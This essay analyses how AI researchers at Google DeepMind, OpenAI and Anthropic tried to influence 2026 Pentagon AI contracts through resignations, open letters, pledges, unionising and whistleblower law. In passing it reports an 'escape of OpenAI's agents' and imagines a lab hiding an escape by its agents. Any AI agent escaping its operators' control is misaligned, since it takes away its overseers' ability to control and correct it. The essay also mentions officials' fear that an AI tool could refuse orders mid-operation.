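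A Google researcher worried about domestic surveillance could therefore have found somewhat better terms at OpenAI and much better ones at Anthropic. Only someone who objected to supplying the military at all would have found the three companies nearly alike.

### The case for the terms

The Pentagon mainly argued that a private company should not decide how the armed forces operate. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that "military authority and operational control" belonged to the president and the Pentagon. Voters can remove a president, and courts can stop an unlawful order, but nobody elects the head of an AI lab. Amodei partly agreed. He accepted that the government makes military decisions and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

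Officials also worried about reliability. After an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the inquiry raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Even so, a commander has good reason to avoid a tool that might refuse an order mid-operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, criticized Judge Lin for giving this uncertainty too little weight.

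WFMD reported that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in either use that Anthropic had ruled out: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the Pentagon would have given up little by writing both limits into the contract. But Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggests that the two sides may have meant different things by "surveillance" and "autonomous." Anthropic said the last offer it received included legal language that would have let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards "at will." A spokesman's assurance also could not guarantee how later officials would use more capable models under the same contract.

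Google told its staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has argued that AI companies must work with democratic governments to help democratic values prevail. He also prefers to be involved when safety questions come up. A company that walks away can't raise objections later, and another lab, perhaps with fewer scruples, will probably take its place; xAI had signed before Anthropic refused.

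### Turner's campaign at Google DeepMind

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent the early months of 2026 trying to stop Google from signing a deal with the Pentagon. This account of his effort comes almost entirely from his own writing, including *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, and the executives he criticizes might tell it differently.

Turner started his campaign in January, after federal officers killed two people in Minneapolis. He wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the immigration agencies involved. He widened the campaign when the Pentagon began demanding unrestricted use of AI models.

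Turner decided against repeating the tactics of 2018. Google had already ignored a large petition about immigration enforcement, and he judged that losing 100 ordinary research engineers would not matter to the company, because AI teams depend on a few people who are very hard to replace. He thought ten of those people might be enough, or even one. He was betting that one star was worth more to Google than a hundred ordinary engineers, whereas in the earlier invented example the hundred were together worth twice as much as the star.

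He also thought a group of senior people would be easy to break up. The company could offer some of them large retention bonuses (he imagined $15 million each), and once a few accepted, the others would doubt that anyone was prepared to leave.

Turner chose to appeal to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models. Dean was roughly the company's 30th employee, and colleagues revered him. In 2018 he had signed a public pledge never to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner reasoned that someone who took the pledge seriously would have to leave if Google accepted "any lawful use" terms, so he would only be asking Dean to keep a promise. Turner collected about 250 signatures from DeepMind and Google's research division on a petition asking Dean to oppose the deal. Several senior colleagues privately agreed to back Dean if he confronted Google's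 chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

In March Dean signed a court brief in which Google and OpenAI employees supported Anthropic. Turner had encouraged him to sign, and was pleasantly surprised that a top executive would publicly break the company's silence. When the two had lunch on March 17, Turner brought a 25-page proposal that Dean could take to Pichai. Turner expected that a vague demand for a better contract would produce one that only looked better.

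The proposal combined contract language with internal oversight. It would have ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and untargeted profiling of people, while allowing uses such as missile defense. Dean, as chief scientist, would appoint a seven-member review body to advise on contracts, with two seats for Google's cloud division. The body could delay a deal by at most ten days. Pichai could overrule it, but a yearly report to all AI staff would disclose that he had. Google could dissolve the body only after giving notice and disclosing any violations the body had found.

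Dean did not take up the suggestion that he lead the review body, and Turner has not disclosed what else they discussed. On April 1 Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff. They passed him to junior colleagues, who liked the proposal but said he would hear nothing for months. Turner pointed out that the Pentagon's deadline was July 8, but the senior staff never gave him their assessment. Senior managers had meanwhile assured him that Google would not agree to such terms. At 11:45 one night, he learned from a group chat that Google had signed.

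Turner infers that Dean never threatened to leave, because otherwise the contract would contain at least some binding limits. That is plausible, but Dean might also have made the threat without success, or argued in private for something smaller. Without evidence that anyone threatened to leave, we can't tell from the campaign whether a threat would have worked. The campaign does show a weakness in depending on one prominent person, as Turner's plan did, because an organizer who relies on a hundred colleagues can lose twenty and continue.

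Even a successful threat might not have changed what the military could buy. Turner concedes the Pentagon would have rejected his terms and xAI would still have supplied it. He hoped Google would then walk away. He thought that if Google had shown such independence earlier, it might have built a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Dean left Google in August to found a company. Nothing public links his departure to the contract, so it counts as ordinary turnover unless he says otherwise. According to Turner, Pichai tried to keep him. Dean evidently could afford to leave and had something he wanted to do next, so a threat to quit in March would have been credible.

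### Resignations from June to October

Turner left on June 9. He had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was still unemployed when he published his account. Days later, news broke that René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for the security of Google's Android software, was also leaving over the Pentagon contracts. The headline of Collins (2026), *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*, comes from Mayrhofer's criticism.

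Two more researchers resigned in October. Andreas Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and little ability to see them, and that Google's oversight was also too weak for it to develop superintelligence safely. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electricity grids. She also objected to Google's work for the Israeli military. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped working the day after news of the April deal, using sick leave and vacation time. She resigned almost six months later.

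The BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) mentions other staff who had left or were about to. Nobody has published a full count. Liguori said her contract barred her from criticizing Google for life, so others may well have left for the same reason she did and said nothing. Google replied that it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation. It defended its process for reviewing contracts and did not offer to change this one.

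These resignations were spread over more than four months, which gave managers time to replace each person who left. A current DeepMind employee told the BBC that many people who had joined for its original mission could leave and that people early in their careers could take their places, which the employee called "a changing of the guard." If the newcomers object less to military work, each resignation leaves fewer employees likely to join the next protest.

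### Where protest still had an effect

The New York Times reported in March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract after its employees protested in 2018. The court brief that Dean and his colleagues signed added to the officials' concern that Google might agree to a new contract and then back out again. This is unusual evidence that quitting and protest can restrain a government as well as an employer, because a government that expects a supplier's staff to rebel may choose another supplier.

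The hesitation had ended by the time Google signed, about six weeks after the report. Such hesitation could also hurt dissenters in the long run. A government that fears staff revolts may prefer labs whose employees keep quiet, or demand contracts that are harder to leave. A lab that wants the work then has a reason to hire people who won't object.

OpenAI made a clearer concession. Its February deal angered many of its researchers, some customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned, according to Nolan. The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026) reports that Altman apologized for actions he called "opportunistic and sloppy." OpenAI renegotiated parts of the contract but did not withdraw from the deal. The resignation may have contributed fairly little, since the boycott was part of the same backlash and directly threatened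 revenue.

Google stopped bidding for a military drone contract, apparently after an internal ethics review. Turner took this as a sign that the review process can still block some projects. No one has shown that resignations, or the fear of them, caused the withdrawal. A drone contract has an obvious military purpose that reviewers can assess, but under "any lawful use" terms Google may never learn what its models are used for, so reviewers have much less to object to.

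### Google in 2018 and 2026

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified AI contract, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What Google supplied | Software to flag objects in drone footage | Gemini models for any lawful purpose |
| Value | $15 million over 18 months | Unclear (Anthropic's 2025 agreement was worth up to $200 million) |
| Stage at which staff protested | Contract running, with renewal ahead | Negotiations that Google did not announce |
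| Signatures | About 4,000 | About 600, later about 1,000 |
| Resignations | About a dozen by mid-May | At least four named people by October |
| Rivals | Amazon and Microsoft wanted the same work | Seven other companies agreed to supply classified networks, and Anthropic refused the terms |
| Likely cost of refusing | Lost business | Lost business and possible government penalties |
| Google's AI principles on weapons | None at first, then a prohibition in June | Prohibition removed in February 2025 |
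| Ways to organize | Open mailing lists and an internal social network | Many lists and the network closed |
| Outcome | Google let the contract lapse | Google signed and defended the contract |

The smaller number of signatures in 2026 does not prove that fewer people objected. The Maven letter circulated for months, while Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported the 2026 letter on April 27, just as Google was signing the deal. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues had not heard of the deal. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported that more than 20 directors and vice presidents signed the letter openly. One organizer told the Financial Times that opposition within DeepMind was almost unanimous. Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026) reported that DeepMind's British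 staff voted in May to unionize.

In 2018 Google also had an easier way out, because it could finish the work it had promised and decline to renew the contract without breaking it or openly defying the government. In 2026 it would have had to turn down a direct demand from an administration that had just punished another company for refusing.

### Whether convergence explains the defeat

The Maven protest succeeded even though Google's closest rivals wanted the same work, so similar choices by direct competitors can't fully explain why the result was different in 2026. But researchers did have worse alternatives by May 2026. OpenAI and xAI had signed, and Anthropic was the only leading American lab known to have refused the terms.

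The government's punishment of Anthropic probably mattered more, because it made refusing much more expensive. If replacing an ordinary engineer costs $1 million, as in the earlier invented example, Google would have lost $600 million if all 600 of the letter's early signers had quit. Anthropic puts its losses from the designation in the billions. A similar penalty might hurt Google less, since Google has many other sources of revenue, but it also sells a lot to the government and was fighting antitrust cases. Its managers could reasonably have refused to take that risk even if every other lab had better terms.

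The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic more easily because other labs were willing to replace it, and seeing Anthropic excluded gave those labs more reason to sign. If OpenAI and Google had both refused in February, excluding all three would have left the military without most of the best American models.

The larger size of the contracts is a weaker explanation. Even $200 million over two years would be a tiny part of Google's revenue, as the Maven money was. The company may have cared more about later contracts, since Hegseth wants AI throughout the armed forces, but in 2018 its sales team already expected rapid growth from Maven.

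Ordinary staff had also lost bargaining power for reasons unrelated to the Pentagon. Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, blamed layoffs and managers' hopes that AI would replace engineers. Both make quitting riskier for employees and losing them less of a problem for employers. The closing of internal forums made it harder for objectors to find one another, which would have weakened a petition even if every rival had refused the contract. Neither change had much effect on a star like Dean, who still had plenty of alternatives and could reach Pichai without a mailing list.

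Google had also removed a rule that objectors could have used. Hassabis has said that when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. Google's 2018 principles ruled out AI for weapons and some kinds of surveillance, and DeepMind signed the pledge against lethal autonomous weapons that same year.

On February 4, 2025, Hassabis co-wrote a post announcing new AI principles without those prohibitions. They call for human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, and Turner says Google now asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Hassabis later said that "nothing's changed about our principles." He may have been referring to the company's values, since the rules had clearly changed. In 2026 staff could no longer point to a ban on weapons work in Google's principles, so they mostly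 had to persuade managers that a contract's harms outweighed its benefits. They could still cite DeepMind's 2018 pledge, which Turner says the contract appears to violate, but it didn't cover surveillance or stop Google from signing.

OpenAI faced the same government as Google and similar rivals, but it made some concessions. The main difference seems to be public attention. OpenAI announced its deal within hours of Trump's ban on Anthropic, and ChatGPT users could easily switch to another chatbot. Google signed two months later, said very little, and drew much less scrutiny, even from its own staff. Concessions were therefore possible despite the threat of punishment and rivals offering the same terms, at least when customers were also angry.

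Anthropic's appeal may help show whether fear of the government or the similarity of the labs' terms mattered more. If the full court strikes down the remaining designation, refusing the Pentagon will become less dangerous, while the other labs' contracts will stay the same. If Google's staff then win better terms at the next renewal, fear of the government was probably the main obstacle in 2026. If managers still refuse and point to their rivals' contracts, the similarity of terms will look more important.

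### Whether objectors moved to Anthropic

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, so the bargaining model predicts that some objectors at other labs would move there. There is little evidence either way. Zeki Data's count of DeepMind researchers moving to Anthropic covers only about four months after Google signed, and the employees who explained those departures did not mention military work. Turner joined no other lab, and the reports on Mayrhofer, Kirsch and Liguori do not say that any of them went to Anthropic.

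Anthropic would suit some objectors much better than others. It refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, so a researcher who objected only to those uses could work there in good conscience. But it was willing to continue with the rest. Its military terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, and Amodei listed operational planning among the Pentagon's uses of Claude. Liguori, who did not want to help any army, would have had much the same objection at Anthropic as at Google.

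The government's penalties could also have made Anthropic a less attractive employer, by reducing the value of its shares or making its future uncertain. The penalties don't seem to have deterred many people, since Anthropic kept hiring from DeepMind and later prepared a stock market listing. But a lab can hire only so many people, and the ordinary engineers whose resignations Turner thought Google would ignore are also the least likely to get an offer.

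Researchers could test the prediction by tracking the job changes of people who signed protest letters under their own names. If signers at Google moved to Anthropic more often than non-signers in similar jobs, and the difference appeared only after April, the contract probably influenced where they went. The directors and vice presidents who signed openly would be a good place to start because their next jobs will be easy to find.

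## Substitutes for quitting alone: joint letters, pledges, unions and legal protection

When labs offer the same terms, researchers who object gain nothing by moving between them, but they might regain some leverage by acting together with colleagues at other labs. In 2026 they signed two joint letters and discussed pledges to stop work or resign together, while staff at Google DeepMind in London campaigned for a union. New laws also protect some employees who stay and report dangers.

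### Why rivals' staff gain by acting together

In the earlier invented example, a lab's rivals had accepted the same contract. The lab expected to lose only five engineers over it, at a total cost of $5 million, while refusing alone could have cost it $40 million.

Suppose instead that engineers at three labs jointly ask all three to turn the contract down. If all three do, the customer has nobody else to buy from and may return with better terms, so refusing might cost each lab only $10 million. Engineers also become harder to replace, because each lab usually hires from the other two, whose engineers have made the same demand. If replacing each engineer now costs $3 million, losing five costs $15 million, and each lab should refuse the contract, even though the engineers are no more willing to quit than before.

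Each lab would still do best by signing while the other two refused, so the plan works only if managers believe their rivals will also refuse. It also fails if a fourth lab, whose staff did not take part, can supply the customer. xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms before staff at Google and OpenAI organized.

### Two letters across rival labs

| | "We Will Not Be Divided" | "Pacing the Frontier" |
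|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2026 | July 28, 2026 |
| Addressed to | Leaders of Google and OpenAI | US government |
| Request | Keep refusing two military uses of AI | Help build tools for slowing automated AI development |
| Signatures | Over 200 by February 27, later nearly 1,000 | 1,134 on the first day, 1,324 by early August |
| Anonymous signers | About half | Just under a quarter on the first day |
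| What the companies did | Both signed Pentagon contracts | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

The signers of the February letter applied the reasoning behind joint action almost exactly, as they believed the Pentagon was playing on each company's fear that its rival would accept the terms first. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote (quoted in Reece, 2026). They asked Google and OpenAI to stand together against domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on February 27. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. The organizers, who worked for neither company, had verified that every signer was a current employee. TechRadar's *Hundreds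 of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later reported close to 1,000 signatures.

That same Friday, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, and Google signed one in April. A manager at Google needed to know what OpenAI's executives would do, but the letter showed only where some employees stood. The signers also didn't threaten to quit or stop work. They may have contributed to the backlash that led OpenAI to renegotiate parts of its contract, but they did not keep the companies to a common position.

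"Pacing the Frontier" was much more popular with employers. Its signers warned that automated AI research might move too fast for people to understand or control the results, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development," but did not yet ask any lab to slow down.

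A copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 533 signers from Anthropic on the first day, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison later recorded 1,324 signers in total. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, in the newsletter thezvi, reproduces Andrew Trask's estimate that signers made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. xAI was conspicuously missing. The signers included Coxon, Kirsch and Liguori, who all resigned publicly within months.

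Many of the other signatories ran the companies. Anthropic's chief executive signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Signing was therefore fairly safe, which may explain why fewer people stayed anonymous than in February. The letter also put little pressure on employers, since it asked for nothing they opposed.

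The signers' published comments show that they did not all want the same thing, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world had to coordinate a slowdown to survive, while a colleague was "not in favor of stopping." Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signers he had spoken to did not want a pause. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, thought the letter badly understated the danger. He compared its opening to bridge engineers promising better commutes when some experts expected the bridge to collapse. thezvi replied that vaguer wording was needed to get so many signatures.

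So far the letter has mainly affected politics. In a September statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to agree immediately on a joint framework for pacing development. The letter made such a demand easier to defend, because the labs' own leaders had said they might need to slow down. But the letter wasn't the only influence, since the escape of OpenAI's agents a week before it was published had already alarmed many of the same people.

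### Pledges to stop work together

A pledge can go further than a letter's statement of belief by showing what signers are willing to give up. A proposal from May 2026 would have researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek promise to stop advancing AI models for a set number of months. The pledge would bind them only if enough of their peers made it too. Signers could take leave, walk out, or come to work and refuse everything except safety research. A website would publish the number of signers at each lab without naming the labs, so that people could see how close the pledge was to taking effect and plan for it.

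Organizers need to choose the trigger carefully. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the labs employ 3,000 researchers who make models more capable, and the pledge is to stop work for six months. Each researcher would give up $250,000 of a $500,000 annual salary. Almost nobody would pay that to stop alone, but some would if enough colleagues joined them.

| Signers needed | Researchers willing to sign | Stoppage? |
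|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | No |
| 500 | 350 | No |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | Yes |
| 2,000 | 1,400 | No |

A low trigger attracts few signers because a small stoppage would achieve little and the labs could easily fire everyone involved. A trigger of 2,000 feels safer, so more people sign, but still fewer than 2,000. Organizers can't know in advance how many people would sign at each trigger, so the proposal begins with an anonymous survey asking researchers what would persuade them to sign.

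The stoppage in the example has only 100 signers to spare. If a lab offered 101 of them $1 million each to withdraw, it could prevent a six-month stoppage for $101 million. Keeping signers' names secret makes such offers harder, but also makes it easier for signers to break their promise unnoticed.

A single total can also hide an uneven split between labs. If 1,100 people signed in the same proportions as on the first day of "Pacing the Frontier", about 517 would work at Anthropic, 320 at OpenAI, 185 at Google and 60 at Meta. Nearly half the people stopping work would then be from Anthropic, while its rivals kept most of their staff. Organizers could require at least 200 signers at each of the three largest labs, but here Google would fall short and nobody would stop. By one estimate from May 2026, labs such as Meta, xAI and DeepSeek were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a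 year-long stoppage would need their staff too. Chinese researchers might face much greater risks than Americans for joining.

Even a successful stoppage might not delay AI very long. If 1,100 of 3,000 researchers stopped work, and the power law for research speed discussed earlier held for so large a change, progress would slow by about 18 percent on Redwood's guess and 8 percent on Anthropic's. A six-month stoppage would then cause a delay of two to five weeks, which AI agents could shorten by taking over some of the work. The main effect would probably be on the public and governments, which would see a thousand well-paid experts give up their salaries over a danger they had helped create. If few researchers were willing to sign, legislators would have a reason not to rely on the industry to restrain itself.

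Organizers would also have to check that signers really work at the labs. The organizers of the February letter did this for hundreds of employees, including anonymous ones. But an employer can find out who is involved from an email sent to a work address, and a leaked list would be more dangerous for people planning a stoppage than for people who had signed a letter. Signers would also need a way to withdraw when they changed jobs, or the count would gradually become inaccurate.

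### Red lines that trigger resignation

Under another proposal from 2026, employees would agree to resign together if their lab crossed certain red lines. Managers would find hundreds of identical commitments easier to believe than one researcher's threat. An outside organization could hold the signatures and tell the lab only the number. Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault, uses encryption to connect people who name the same person. A similar method could keep signers' names hidden until enough had joined.

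Employees who agree to resign together have to decide which events should trigger the agreement. Few people would give up millions of dollars in unvested shares over a minor lapse, so managers would not believe a threat to resign over one. If the agreement covers only disasters, resigning may come too late to help. Colleagues could also argue for months about whether a serious but vague trigger, such as "racing to AGI", had been met.

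Managers can work around a more exactly worded pledge. Suppose Google's staff had agreed to resign if the company allowed the Pentagon to use its AI for domestic mass surveillance. Managers could have pointed to the contract's nonbinding wording against that use and told staff that the condition for resigning had not been met. If staff had instead agreed to resign over any military contract that did not let Google veto forbidden uses, the company might have negotiated a veto with so many exceptions that it could never use it.

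An independent arbiter could look past the wording and decide whether a lab had kept to the line. But signers would have to trust the arbiter with a decision that could end their jobs, and the arbiter might not be allowed to see a classified contract. Objective events, such as a lab withdrawing a published safety rule, are easier to judge, though a lab that expects trouble can leave the rule in place and stop following it.

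Neither proposal appears to have led to a working pledge. OpenAI's employees came close to one in November 2023, when most of them threatened to leave together. But they had a single employer, a simple demand and a standing job offer from Microsoft. Researchers who wanted several labs to slow down would have none of these advantages.

### The union drive at DeepMind

DeepMind's British staff have gone furthest toward a permanent organization. In May 2026, a week after Google signed its Pentagon contract, they asked the company to recognize two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Nolan reported that 98 percent of the CWU members at DeepMind who voted had backed the request, though the wider staff had not yet voted. The staff seeking recognition wanted Google to stop supplying its AI to the American and Israeli militaries, restore its old promise not to build weapons or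 certain surveillance tools, create an independent ethics body, and give individual employees the right to refuse work on moral grounds.

The campaign's plans included "research strikes", in which employees would stop work on core products such as Gemini while remaining employed. This could hurt Google without the loss of campaign members that resignations cause. There is no public evidence that a research strike has taken place. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), Liguori, who supported the union before resigning, said that the labs could not afford strikes but that DeepMind's staff were not close to striking.

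DeepMind turned down the request on May 20 but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). John Chadfield of the CWU complained that managers had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and had also listened to staff who opposed the union. On November 12 the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order a ballot that binds the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). At the start of December, the organizers expected a vote soon. Estimates of how many people the union would represent range from about 1,000 to 1,200.

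A new British law gives unions a right to enter workplaces, which has made it easier for them to recruit members. Google has agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026).

Winning the ballot would not give staff a say over military contracts. DeepMind's managers argue that the union could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, and they are largely right under British law. An employer that the committee forces to recognize a union has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. British strikers also lose important legal protections unless their dispute is mainly about employment matters. A demand for a right to refuse certain projects would probably meet that condition more easily than a demand that Google drop a customer.

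The union has not won recognition or a change to any contract. It has given objectors a way to stay in touch after Google closed many of its internal forums, and an organization that survives when one of them leaves. Employees told Steinhorn that managers had hesitated to fight the union too hard, partly because of the bad publicity from Liguori's resignation. They also said the company worries a lot about losing people.

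### What American labor law allows

Most frontier researchers work in the United States, where unions are rare in their field. Steinhorn cites government figures showing that 3.7 percent of workers in computer and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with 10 percent elsewhere. High pay and shares have given them little reason to join. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* suggests that AI and the industry's links to immigration enforcement may change this. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that some people at Anthropic are interested in organizing too.

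Three features of the National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on private-sector unions, would limit what they could achieve:

- **Subjects:** An employer must bargain over wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment." It may discuss its customers, its corporate governance or the pace of its research, but a union can't compel it to.
- **Supervisors:** The law does not protect the right of supervisors to unionize. A supervisor is someone who can hire, fire, discipline or direct other workers, among other powers, using independent judgment. This could exclude many senior researchers, whose departure a lab would fear most.
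- **Strikes:** Since a Supreme Court decision in 1938, employers have been able to hire permanent replacements for people who strike over economic demands. The strikers keep a claim to later openings but may wait a long time for one. An employer can't permanently replace people who strike over its own unfair labor practices, such as firing union organizers.

AI labs could also replace strikers with AI. OnLabor's *Automation as Retaliation* argues that the law is unclear about employers who automate the jobs of economic strikers, and that these employers should have to prove a legitimate business reason. A lab whose models already do much of its research could probably give such a reason, because it would already have been planning to automate the work.

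Some supporters of unions think people exaggerate these limits. A team leader who assigns tasks but can't discipline anyone may not count as a supervisor. The legal right to replace strikers is of little use to an employer if only a few thousand people can do the job and most of them work for rivals. Unions have also extended bargaining to new subjects. For example, the Culinary Union in Las Vegas won a contract that requires employers to negotiate before they bring AI into the workplace.

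A union could also make dissent safer without bargaining over a military contract. Collective agreements often bar employers from firing people without good cause. They can also provide severance pay, help for workers on visas, and shares that keep vesting during a strike. In the bargaining model, workers with these terms lose less by leaving or refusing a task. Hossam Nasr, a Microsoft engineer who objected to the company's work for the Israeli military, told In These Times that Microsoft fired him the day after he organized a vigil on its campus in October 2024 (*AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*). With a good-cause clause, he could have asked an arbitrator to overturn the decision.

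This argument is persuasive about protecting workers but less so about giving them control over a lab's decisions, since a lab might accept all these terms and still sign the contract. A union at one lab also leaves that lab's rivals free to take the business. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* examines *sectoral bargaining*, in which workers negotiate standards for a whole industry at once. A personal right to refuse military work could then apply at every lab, and no lab would lose staff or customers to a rival for granting it. American law generally lets employers choose whether to bargain as a group, so sectoral bargaining would need either new legislation or the labs' consent. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* also calls for changes to federal policy.

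### Protection for people who speak up

Whistleblower laws help employees warn outsiders without resigning first, but they usually protect reports of illegal conduct, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal. In 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote publicly that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns about risk, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

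California has partly closed this gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars frontier labs from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the lab has broken no law. Catastrophic risks include events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The largest labs must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on their response. But the special protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so Coxon, who trained models, would probably not have qualified.

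In the European Union, a general whistleblower law has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who report to the authorities and, in some cases, those who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act. It does not apply in Britain, where DeepMind's staff rely on an older national law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would protect employees nationwide who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law or serious public dangers involving AI. It would also prevent employers from making staff sign those rights away.

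These laws fit some complaints much better than others. An engineer who learned that a lab was hiding an escape by its AI agents would have something specific to report. A researcher who objected to "any lawful use" terms usually would not, because the contract is legal and the harm may be years away. There is also little evidence of how well the laws work, because they are new and successful reports may never become public.

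Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reports employees' complaints that Google DeepMind's lifelong ban on criticism kept them from telling the public about AI. Google began to reverse its position on silencing former staff after Liguori made her contract public, and Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, credits her with helping to force the change. Liguori had found no other frontier lab with a clause as strict, which made Google's harder to defend. The change should make it easier for others to explain why they left, but it did not affect the military contracts she had resigned over.

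### Whether antitrust law reaches employees

Joint action by companies carries its own legal risk. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. One OpenAI employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier" had warned that coordinating a slowdown would raise antitrust problems.

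Employees who act together face less antitrust risk than their employers would. Antitrust law forbids competing companies to agree to restrict what they sell, but Congress exempted most ordinary union activity because a strike might otherwise count as an illegal agreement to withhold labor. The courts also generally protect people and companies that jointly ask the government to act, even if the result would reduce competition. That protection should cover the request in "Pacing the Frontier", though not necessarily a private agreement among the labs to slow down before the government acts.

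A coordinated stoppage is harder to classify because its purpose would be to slow AI rather than raise pay. The nearest precedents involve American dockworkers who refused to handle Soviet cargo after the invasion of Afghanistan. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled that a law that keeps federal courts from stopping many strikes still applied despite the dockworkers' political motive. But in another case that year, it held that their union had broken labor law by harming companies that had no part in the dispute. A union that refused to work on AI for the Pentagon might face similar arguments.

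The exemption is also weaker when workers join with employers to restrain a market, so a pledge among researchers at several labs would be legally safer if executives took no part. That would exclude many of the people who gave "Pacing the Frontier" its weight.
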